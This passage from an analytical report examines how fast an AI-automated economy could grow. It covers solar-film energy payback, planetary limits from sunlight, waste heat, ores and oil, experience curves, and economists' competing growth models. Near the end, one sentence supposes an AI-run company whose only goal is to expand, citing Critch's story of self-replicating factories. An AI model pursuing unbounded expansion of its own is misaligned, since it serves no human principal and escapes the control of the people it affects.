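A building time of two to three weeks is extremely optimistic, given that Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If every factory took 168 days, Binder's method would give a doubling time of about a month for the system with storage and a long line. When he replaced his lightweight factories with ones that contain as much equipment as today's, he got a doubling time of 32 days, not counting building time. Both changes together would give roughly two months.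 Binder's four designs would still double within about a month if materials spent 12 days in transit or storage each time they moved.

### What the energy limit leaves out

All these figures are lower limits on the doubling time, because Binder fills in only the parts of his matrix that concern energy and sets everything else to zero, as if trucks, robots and chips required nothing except the energy in the factories he lists. Adding the missing requirements could only slow growth. He has therefore shown that energy alone doesn't rule out doubling in weeks, which is much weaker than showing that an economy could double that fast.

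Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips. These have long supply chains with many precise steps, and their minimum time is harder to work out from basic physics than a solar panel's. If other industries kept their present methods, the economy would still take more than five months to double with the new energy system, since even free energy would allow a growth rate of only 1.5 per year. To double in weeks, it would need machine tools, trucks and chip plants redesigned as radically as his power station.

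### How much of the design is proven?

No one appears to have published an independent engineering check of the whole design, but researchers have tested some of its parts. Perovskite panels are just entering the market, mostly as a coating on ordinary silicon. Sekkat and colleagues report that the best laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 30.1% efficiency, above the 28% record Binder cites. His assumption of 25% for mass-produced film is ambitious, since large panels are usually less efficient than small laboratory cells.

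Perovskites are also less durable than silicon. Silicon panels last 25 to 30 years, while Sekkat and colleagues consider the lifetime of perovskite panels uncertain. A short lifetime would matter less in a fast-growing system than in an ordinary solar farm. If the system doubled every 16 days, perovskite film more than 64 days old would make up at most a sixteenth of the total, so losing it would slow growth only a little, though film that failed after two weeks would be a serious problem.

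Manufacturing energy is a larger uncertainty. Beck's figure for making today's panels is 1.2 megawatt-hours per kilowatt, about 260 times Binder's figure for the film. Most of the difference comes from the film's low weight, which is plausible, but nobody has made a film this light that works outdoors for a year. It might need thicker plastic or better moisture barriers. If making the film took ten times as much energy as Binder expects, the payback time of the system with storage and a long line would rise from ten days to about 26. The effect is fairly modest because most of the energy goes into making other parts.

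The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year (8,760 hours). This is one of the less worrying gaps, since Binder calculates that a simpler catalyst would reduce the batteries' efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

Claude also estimated the size and building time of the factories. Binder compared the ten most important processes with the corresponding American industries and found that, for the same output, most of his factories would contain up to six times less energy than today's, while two would contain more. The largest gap is in local transport, where he assumes 19 times less because his vehicles would run day and night. He warns readers not to take the precise numbers too seriously, but considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many parts.

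Weather could be a bigger obstacle than any single component. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* objected that four hours of batteries would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Twelve hours would cover a night but not a cloudy week. Beck calculates how making the supply reliable would affect the energy return of a Central European system with 80% wind and 20% solar. Without storage, the system returns 11 to 16 times the energy invested in it over its lifetime. With 24 hours of batteries, it returns only 0.7 to 2.3 times, so in the worst case it would use more energy than it supplied. Storing hydrogen for the winter gives a higher return than the batteries do, at 3.4 to 7.7 times.

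Beck's results don't contradict Binder's, because Beck assumes ordinary batteries and a much darker climate. Over its single year, Binder's system would return about 35 times the energy used to make its equipment. But the comparison shows how much this result depends on a sunny location. Factories in a desert could stop when it was cloudy and lose some output, while factories in Germany would need far more storage or a power line from the Sahara. A 3,000-kilometre line would nearly triple the energy payback time, to 28 days.

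### Would nanotechnology be faster?

Molecular machines, if anyone could build them, might copy themselves far faster than factories can. Binder argues that they would still have most of the same energy requirements. The strength of a material's chemical bonds limits how much energy each kilogram can store and also determines how much energy it takes to make. Most batteries therefore take much more energy to build than they can hold, and smaller machinery would not change that. The main exception is storing energy in something nature has already made, such as iron ore. Transmission lines would also still need enough metal to carry the current. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would therefore take weeks to double.

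An energy system could avoid transmitting and storing power if each machine ran on the sunlight that fell on it and stopped at night. The thickness of the solar film would then limit how fast the system could grow, and Binder can't rule out an energy supply that doubles in several days. Algae already live this way and can double in hours, but they don't produce electricity or build anything large and rigid.

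Even local machines would have to be extremely thin to multiply as fast as some proposals suggest. Freitas and Merkle's replicators might copy themselves in 17 minutes if they had enough energy. If they ran on the same 40 watts per square metre as Binder's film, and building them took only the minimum energy that the film's materials allow, they could weigh no more than about five grams per square metre, a twentieth as much as the film. Anything heavier would need fuel or electricity from elsewhere, and someone would have to build the system that supplied it.

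## How many doublings would Earth allow, and could growth speed up before they run out?

Payback and building times limit how quickly an economy can double, and the size of the Earth limits how many times it can. Sunlight and land leave room for roughly 8 to 13 doublings of today's energy use, though waste heat could stop growth sooner. Ten doublings would take ten years at one a year, but only seven months at one every three weeks. An economy that started by doubling yearly might therefore reach these limits before it could double every few weeks.

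### Sunlight and land

The world uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, while about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives figures that imply the sunlight is about 8,600 times current use, enough for about 13 doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would need all that sunlight after 13 years, and one that doubled it every three weeks would need it after nine months. Even if the true limit were twice as high, it would allow only one more doubling.

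Nobody could turn all the sunlight reaching Earth into electricity. Clouds, snow and bare ground reflect about 30% back into space, and panels convert only part of the rest. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people now use. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people might harvest 5–10% of the sunlight. Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that covering all land with his plastic solar film would produce 6,000 terawatts.

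| Energy supply | Multiple of today's use | Doublings | Time at one every three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 8,600 | 13 | 9 months |
| Solar power on Earth (Davidson and colleagues) | 3,000 | 11½ | 8 months |
| 5–10% of all sunlight (Shulman, to 80,000 Hours) | 500–1,000 | 9–10 | 6–7 months |
| Solar film on all land (*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*) | 330 | 8 | 6 months |

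Binder's figure is high for land because it assumes that all land, including Antarctica and farmland, would yield the 40 watts per square metre of a sunny site. Floating panels could add more, since most sunlight falls on the oceans. Shulman notes that most of the ocean lies outside any country's territory, and that people rich enough to have the choice might prefer to leave it empty.

Output could double perhaps two or three more times than energy use. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, and factories could use less energy to make materials, but these are one-off gains.

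People might also stop well before reaching any of these limits. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) considers ten scenarios for the world 1,000 years from now, and in all of them people use less energy than sunlight supplies.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is negligible today. But if the energy came from reactors or fuel, six doublings of energy use would raise waste heat 64-fold, to about 2.6 watts per square metre. At one doubling every three weeks, that would take 18 weeks.

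The Earth has to get warmer to radiate the extra heat into space. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, the eventual warming is

*ΔT = T₀ [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]*,

where *Q* is the waste heat per square metre and *T₀* is the present average temperature, 288 degrees above absolute zero. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

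| Doublings of non-solar energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 10 | 3°C |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C |
| 13 | 330 | 70°C |

The model leaves out effects, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, that would probably more than double the smaller figures. But the oceans take decades to warm fully. An economy that doubled every three weeks would go from six doublings to ten in 12 weeks, so it could commit the planet to disastrous warming before much of that warming occurred.

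Finding more fuel would not allow more doublings, because waste heat would limit growth first. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the heavy hydrogen in seawater, a possible fuel for fusion reactors, contains enough energy for about 25 billion years at the present rate of use. If energy use doubled every year, the fuel would last about 34 years. But they find that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point after about 14 doublings, or 13 if the calculation starts from the present average temperature of 15°C instead of the −18°C their equations imply. It would become too hot for people to survive outdoors long before that.

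This is why Shulman regards heat as the hardest limit on Earth. A country that ran out of room for solar panels could build reactors, but their heat would warm the whole planet. He compares the problem to climate change and suggests that governments might have to share out quotas for releasing heat.

Solar power is different because most of the sunlight that a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. The electricity turns back into heat when people use it, but that only moves the heat elsewhere. The planet warms only if the panels reflect less light than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heating as

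*(A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)*

for each watt the panels absorb, where *A* is now the share of light that the covered surface reflected and *Aₛ* is the share that the panels reflect.

Suppose a solar panel turns a quarter of the light that strikes it into electricity and reflects a tenth. It needs four watts of sunlight to produce one watt of electricity, and it absorbs 3.6 of them. Desert sand that reflects 35% would have absorbed 2.6, so the panel adds one watt of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear power station. Both figures include the heat from using the electricity. Over ocean, which reflects only about 6% of sunlight, the same panel would cool the planet slightly. Builders could also offset the heating from desert panels by making other surfaces brighter.

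An economy could therefore grow further on solar power than on nuclear power before heat became a problem. But at 40 watts per square metre, supplying 64 times today's energy use would take nearly 30 million square kilometres of film, about the area of Africa.

Growth beyond these limits would have to happen in space. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all the Sun's output would provide about a billion times more energy, enough for 30 more doublings. Shulman expects computing to be among the first industries to move, since chips can send their results to Earth and don't need to be near people.

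### Ores and oil

Shortages of minerals would usually slow growth before they stopped it, because poorer deposits take more equipment to mine. A mine crushes rock and separates out the grains that contain metal, and a smelter turns this concentrate into metal. If the ore contains half as much metal, the mine has to process twice as much rock to produce the same amount of metal, which takes roughly twice the equipment and energy. The smelter needs the same equipment and energy as before, because it still receives the same concentrate.

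Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would take about another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates how far the copper content of ore would fall if the economy grew with today's methods, and how much of the world's recoverable oil and gas that growth would use.

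| Size of economy | Copper in the ore | Equipment per tonne of copper | Share of all oil used | Share of all gas used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 51% | 16% |
| Twice | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 70–80% | 24% |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2 times | More than exists | 48% |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | More than exists | 88% |

Just below the last row, costs might rise abruptly. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms. Some of the metal is in distinct mineral grains that a mill can separate from crushed rock. The rest is scattered atom by atom through ordinary minerals. Extracting it means breaking down the whole rock chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, the boundary between the two forms, known as the mineralogical barrier, is probably at a grade of about 0.1%.

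Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment. It makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so supplies are practically unlimited. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. Iron, the metal a fast-growing economy would need most, has no barrier like copper's, since mining it at ten times today's output would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne.

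Binder calculates that poorer ores would lower the economy's maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. He puts mining at about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would add little to the cost of everything else. He thinks 0.02 is too high, because his calculation assumes that manufacturers never switch to cheaper materials.

A reader of the estimate objected that some metals have no easy substitute. The reader roughly calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would use less as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics. Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in motors withstand heat, is also difficult because it occurs mixed with other rare earths. Miners might have to process 50 to 100 times as much of those as dysprosium. Magnets made without rare earths are about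 a tenth as powerful.

A more serious weakness is that Binder's figures end at ten times today's economy, little more than three doublings. After eight doublings, an economy that used copper as today's does would need about 200 billion tonnes of it. Geologists expect all deposits, including undiscovered ones, to contain 5 or 6 billion tonnes. The estimate of 0.02 is therefore convincing for the first three doublings, but after that the growth rate would depend on how well substitutes worked. Some new technologies would face shortages too. Binder's solar film would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, though seawater could supply the iodine and a different film might not need caesium.

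Oil would run short first. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain, roughly as much as people have already extracted. Binder estimates that a third of past production, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's equipment and structures. Two doublings would require building three times as much again, which would take all the remaining oil. Gas would last for about three doublings and coal for many more. Manufacturers can make liquid fuel from either, but burning them on that scale would cause severe global warming. After two or three doublings, a growing economy would probably have to run mainly on electricity, which would slow its growth at today's costs.

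### Could growth accelerate in time?

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. An experience curve models this as a fixed percentage drop in cost each time total production doubles. For solar panels the drop is 20%, so the cost halves after about three doublings.

Forethought uses such curves to estimate how quickly an industrial explosion would accelerate. If robots and everything used to make them cost half as much to build, the same factories could build twice as many, and the growth rate would double. In past data, costs halved after production doubled 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries, 2 to 10 times in energy, and about three times in the economy as a whole. Computer chips, a famous exception, needed only a fifth of a doubling. The investment firm ARK Invest puts the figure for robots at one doubling but doesn't publish its data. From this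 wide range, Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Suppose it takes three doublings, and the economy doubles once a year at first. The first three doublings take three years. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the next three about six weeks each. After 12 doublings and 5.6 years, the economy is doubling about every three weeks. (If the improvement were gradual instead of coming in steps, this would take about four years.)

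By then the economy would be 4,096 times its starting size. If energy use had grown in proportion from today's level, it would equal nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, more than any of the practical estimates above. The economy would reach a doubling time of three weeks just as it ran out of room to double again. This result depends heavily on how quickly costs fall.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Doublings before the three-week pace | Time taken | Size by then | Doubling time after ten doublings |
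|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 years | 16 times | 9 hours |
| 2 | 8 | 3.8 years | 256 times | 11 days |
| 3 | 12 | 5.6 years | 4,096 times | 6½ weeks |
| 5 | 20 | 9.4 years | 1 million times | 3 months |

The starting speed also matters. If changes to existing methods let the economy double every six months from the start, the three-doubling case would need only nine doublings and 2.6 years to reach the same pace. The economy would then be 512 times today's size, which might just fit within Earth's limits.

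### Counting from robots or from the whole economy

Forethought makes similar assumptions but gets much faster growth, because it starts from the number of humanoid robots instead of the size of the economy. It estimates that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before the Earth was full of them.

Forethought estimated that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots if 5% of sunlight powered them and each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 at the time, so reaching 100 trillion would take a billion-fold increase, or 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of the robot population, it would double ten times, and a one-year doubling time would shrink to about nine hours. Counting from today's energy use instead, the same 5% of sunlight allows only nine doublings, which would shorten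 the doubling time to six and a half weeks.

The larger number of doublings is reasonable for robots alone, since the industry is tiny and can still improve a lot. But during most of those doublings, robot makers could use existing steelworks, power stations and mines. Once robots made up a large part of the economy, those supporting industries would have to grow as fast as the robot industry, and they would have had far fewer doublings in which to improve. Forethought acknowledges that its calculation leaves out this other equipment, and that any part of it with a slower experience curve could slow overall growth.

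Its ceiling also looks too high. A hundred trillion robots would mean two for every three square metres of land. At 80 kilograms each, they would weigh 8 trillion tonnes, about ten times as much as the world's identified iron ore. Forethought's most optimistic case, in which costs fall tenfold with each tenfold rise in production, gives a doubling time of 0.03 seconds. Light could not cross the Earth in that time, so the curve must flatten long before doubling times get that short.

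The best starting point probably lies between the two. Machinery would have to double about four more times than most of the economy, so its makers would gain more experience than power companies or steelmakers. If each doubling of the growth rate took three doublings of production, those four extra doublings would make machinery about 2.5 times cheaper. That would help, but power and steel production would still have to keep up.

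### Why learning might not be enough

Experience curves normally tie improvement to everything an industry has ever made, so they predict a delay before old industries improve much. If a steel industry had already made 30 years' worth of its present output, and output then started doubling every year, cumulative production would take more than four years to double. By then output would be 22 times as high, but the curve would predict only the savings from one doubling of cumulative production. In the three-doubling case, the economy would reach the sunlight limit well before such industries were doubling every three weeks.

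Lower costs also do little to shorten some building times. With a fixed construction lag of three months, making capital 16 times cheaper would shorten a one-year doubling time to about eight weeks, compared with about three weeks if there were no lag.

History gives another reason for doubt. American output grew about ninefold between 1947 and 2017, a little over three doublings. If the experience curve for the whole economy applied to its maximum growth rate, that rate should have roughly doubled. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* found that it more than halved, because companies mostly learned to save labour. Experience curves measure total cost, so they include savings from needing fewer workers, which would be worth little where robot labour was already cheap.

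This evidence is weaker than it appears, because companies had little reason to economise on equipment while labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In an automated economy, the engineers would be AI systems, and they would concentrate on making capital cheaper and quicker to build. Binder expects AI systems to vastly outnumber human minds within a few doublings. Research on that scale could improve production faster than experience alone.

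Engineers could develop redesigns like Binder's solar film before the economy had doubled many times. But to speed up the whole economy's growth, they would need equally radical redesigns throughout industry within the first eight or nine doublings.

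## Why do economists disagree about how fast growth could be?

Economists' models allow almost any growth rate, from today's 2% a year to output that doubles yearly or faster. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much of the work machines will do, and how soon. Economists who forecast slow growth mostly expect some tasks to still need people, while estimates of yearly doubling assume that production no longer needs anyone.

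### Models that allow very fast growth

In 2001 Robin Hanson added machine intelligence to a standard growth model. In the model, AI is expensive at first and does only the jobs in which it has the greatest advantage over people. Later it does most jobs. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports that output grows by 4.3% a year before this change and by roughly 40% a year after it, about as fast as computing improves. At that rate, output would double about every two years.

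Hanson based his later forecast, a doubling time of a week to a month, on how fast humanity had grown in different eras rather than on a model of production. Foragers doubled their numbers roughly every 250,000 years, farming societies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. If another such change sped up growth 60- to 250-fold, as the last two did, a 15-year doubling time would shrink to between three weeks and three months, which is somewhat slower than his own figure. Two changes are a very small sample, and the numbers for prehistory are rough. We also can't tell from past growth rates whether physical steps such as opening a copper mine could be completed within weeks.

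In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek focus on what machines can do. They use a simple equation to show that full automation alone gives a fast but constant growth rate, and that growth accelerates only if better technology raises the output of each machine.

An automated economy could also automate research, so more machines would lead to better machines. Erdil and Besiroglu's review gives the condition for growth to keep accelerating:

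*r + β > 1*.

Here *β* is the percentage by which output rises when machines and other inputs that people can multiply rise by 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Estimated from American data, *r* is only about 0.32, because new ideas have become harder to find. If *β* is 1, each doubling of the economy improves technology by about 25%, and the growth rate doubles after the economy has doubled about three times.

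The condition also partly answers the Foundation for American Innovation's objection that explosive growth fails if returns to capital diminish even slightly. Without better technology, even constant growth would fail if returns diminished slightly. With research at this level, *β* could fall to 0.68 before growth stopped accelerating. But scarce land and ores could push *β* below 0.68, and the estimate of *r* includes many labour-saving improvements, which would matter less once robots were cheap.

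Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also includes investment in AI. Investors buy computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch considers extremely unlikely. It therefore added optional settings that slow investment, for example by making investors uncertain. Even with much tighter bottlenecks, growth in the model usually still accelerated greatly.

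### When a few tasks still need people

Economists who expect slow growth often describe tasks as "weak links", because a shortage of one essential task can hold back everything else. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) showed that such bottlenecks can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly all the work.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential because no amount of the others can fully replace it.

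Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally important tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/*q*, where *q* is the amount of each task done. At first every *q* is 1, so output is 1. If machines then do 95 of the tasks in unlimited amounts while the other five stay as they are, 1/*q* falls to zero for the 95 tasks, the average falls to 0.05, and output rises to 20. Output can't rise further unless more of the other five tasks is done. Most of the gain comes early, since a 100-fold increase in the 95 tasks would already make output almost 17 times as high.

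This example assumes that nobody changes jobs. If all the workers from the 95 tasks moved to the remaining five and did them equally well, each of the five would have 20 times as many workers, and output would rise 400-fold. The table gives the maximum increase in output for different elasticities, including 0.3, the value that *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses for the American economy.

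| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay in their jobs | Workers move to the remaining 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | 20-fold |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| About 0.6 (GATE) | About 100-fold | About 2,000-fold |

The same 5% of tasks could therefore stop growth after less than two doublings or allow about eleven. At an elasticity of 0.5, with workers free to move, the economy would double more than eight times, bringing it close to the limits that sunlight and land impose regardless. Binder's earlier figure of 20-fold growth when people still do one task in 20 matches the row for fixed proportions.

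The speed of growth also depends on how long automation takes. A 20-fold rise means 35% growth a year if it is spread over ten years, but only about 8% if it is spread over 40.

### Charles Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the most detailed case for slow growth. He and Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth.

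Automating only some tasks raises output much less in their model. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and unlimited productivity in all software tasks would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited productivity in office and other cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation in turn. They try two rates of progress:

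- If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Output becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In the faster case, growth explodes once machines have taken over the last human tasks. The equations allow infinite output, which is impossible in reality, because they include no limits on land or energy. In the slower case, whether machines eventually do everything or leave 3% of tasks to people makes no visible difference for 75 years. The low forecast for this century therefore comes from the assumed pace of automation much more than from permanent human tasks.

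That pace rests on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in American business have improved faster than people by 3.6 percentage points a year. If automation had really happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that gap would fall to 0.1 points.

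In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but thinks automation will come much sooner. He therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the version of Jones's fastest scenario that he discusses.

Jones's own conclusion, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that growth can speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. His latest paper is less cautious about what might happen soon. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the automation of cognitive work up to 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main results:

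| Scenario | Share of work that AI does by 2030 | Increase in GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% |

A paper published by the AI company Anthropic describes three scenarios for the AI economy. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). At that rate, the economy would double in about five years. The scenarios show what would follow from different assumptions, and the paper doesn't present any of them as a forecast.

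### Physical work as the last bottleneck

If some work resists automation for a long time, physical work is an obvious candidate. Picking up an unfamiliar object takes far more computing power than doing difficult mathematics, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. In a 2025 model, the economist Pascual Restrepo assumed that computers could eventually do all essential work, which would make workers' share of income fall towards zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes this assumption by making physical work much more expensive, or even impossible, to automate.

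In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and the world's computing capacity grows by 22% a year. At that rate, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Until then, workers keep about half of all income.

The 92-year wait depends almost entirely on the numbers Bara chose. The estimates he cites for the two kinds of work imply a gap of between 100-fold and ten-million-fold, and he uses the top of that range. With a 100-fold gap, the wait would be about 35 years. If computing capacity doubled every year, even the largest gap would take only 27 years to close. Neither kind of work is likely to need infinite computing power, because the human brain controls a pair of hands and does mathematics with the same hardware.

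Bara's result is also more about who earns the income than about how fast output grows. His equations assume an elasticity of 1, so extra cognitive work can always partly make up for scarce physical work. In his example, output grows by about 10% a year even if machines never do any physical work. A lower elasticity seems more realistic, because a steelworks could not keep replacing furnace crews with more planning. Physical work that machines couldn't do would then hold back industry much more than Bara's model suggests.

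### Forecasts for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known low forecast. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his calculation. AI could affect tasks that make up 20% of GDP, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Automating them would cut costs by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of the work. Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

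In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's result. None of their inputs is more than three times his, but none is lower, and the formula multiplies them together. Both calculations measure savings on existing tasks over ten years, so neither estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots built more robots.

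Acemoglu has since acknowledged faster progress in AI without adopting a high growth forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gave his estimate in June as about 0.55% over the next decade. In comments to the Washington Post that MIT News reprinted, Acemoglu said AI had accelerated around the end of 2025 and that newer models were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. In an October discussion in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he called current models' abilities impressive but suggested that AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

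Low forecasts are common outside economics too. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, only slightly faster than the usual forecasts of about 2%. Yet most respondents expected large advances in AI by 2030.

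In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to grow explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable, which would roughly double output in 15 years. They agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce yearly doubling in the 2030s, but only if companies throughout the economy automate quickly, people keep spending on what machines make, someone buys the output, and AI speeds up research without causing devastating cyberattacks. They have also bet publicly that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

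In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published an open letter that seems to suggest the opposite. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, "unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The more than 200 initial signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, Acemoglu among them, and Axios reported within days that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000.

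The letter gives no growth rate or date for this change, although it says AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. Its wording would fit a century of industrialisation squeezed into 20 years, or an economy that doubled every year. That vagueness helps explain how people with very different forecasts could all sign it. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, was more specific about the time available to adapt, saying that earlier technologies gave societies decades, while AI "may give us only a few years".

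### Is full automation the real dispute?

Supporters of fast growth reply to the argument about weak links that, under full automation, machines also do the last 5% of tasks, so no human task remains to hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes in that case. Both sides can therefore accept the same equations and still disagree about whether, and when, machines will be able to do everything.

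This explains much, but not all, of the gap between the forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Some of that disagreement may still be about whether such AI would lead to full automation, since it might lack good robots or companies might be slow to use it. Economists can also disagree about how people would spend their money and whether investors would pay for so many factories.

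Which tasks make up the remaining 5% also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include caring for a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. A shortage of kindergarten teachers could hold down GDP through Baumol's cost disease, but it wouldn't stop an automated steelworks from making the steel for another steelworks.

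Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is different. If machines couldn't install or repair wiring, every new factory would need electricians, and their number would eventually limit industry. For physical capital to grow without being limited by the number of workers, machines would therefore have to do all the work of building, running and repairing other machines, but people could keep many jobs elsewhere.

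Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people may always prefer human teachers, therapists or chess champions, which could slow the growth of measured GDP. But energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively.

Economists who assume full automation can still disagree about how fast the economy could grow. Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, but growth would still depend on the building times, power stations and chip plants discussed earlier. A growth model can produce yearly doubling from one assumed number for the productivity of capital, whereas Binder estimated that number from the equipment that hundreds of industries use.

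### Who would buy the output?

If machines replaced workers, many people would lose the wages they use to buy things. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy based on mass-market production would eventually decline for this reason.

The usual answer to the concern that automation would leave too few buyers is that someone always receives the money from sales. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of goods, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. After full automation it makes 200, and the owners receive everything. If they consume 20 and use 180 to build more factories, they buy the whole output. Demand falls short only if their consumption and investment add up to less than the economy produces. If they still consumed 20 but invested only 100, 80 units would go unsold and factories would cut production.

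In a fast-growing economy, most output would be machinery and buildings, sold mainly to other industries. The calculation of the maximum balanced growth rate assumes that people consume nothing. Ford's objection therefore applies much more strongly to factories that make cars and televisions for workers than to steelworks that supply machine-tool makers.

But owners still need a reason to keep building. A company that wants to sell consumer goods will not build a tenth factory if it expects no customers for the first nine. Moll and Imas include this problem among their doubts about fast growth. Governments could keep people buying by taxing the owners and giving the money to everyone else. Some owners might also invest now to consume much more later.

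States and firms may also want industrial growth for its own sake or to keep up with rivals. A government that feared its neighbour would want more factories, power stations and eventually weapons, whether or not households could afford to buy anything. Similarly, war goods rose to 40% of US output during the Second World War. An AI-run company whose only goal was to expand would not need final customers either, as in Critch's story of factories that build more factories.

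Lack of consumer demand could therefore delay growth, especially if investors lost confidence halfway through. It makes very fast growth less likely in an ordinary market economy, because the owners would have to want machines far more than the things machines usually make. But it isn't a physical limit, and a determined state could overcome it.

### Laws and organisations

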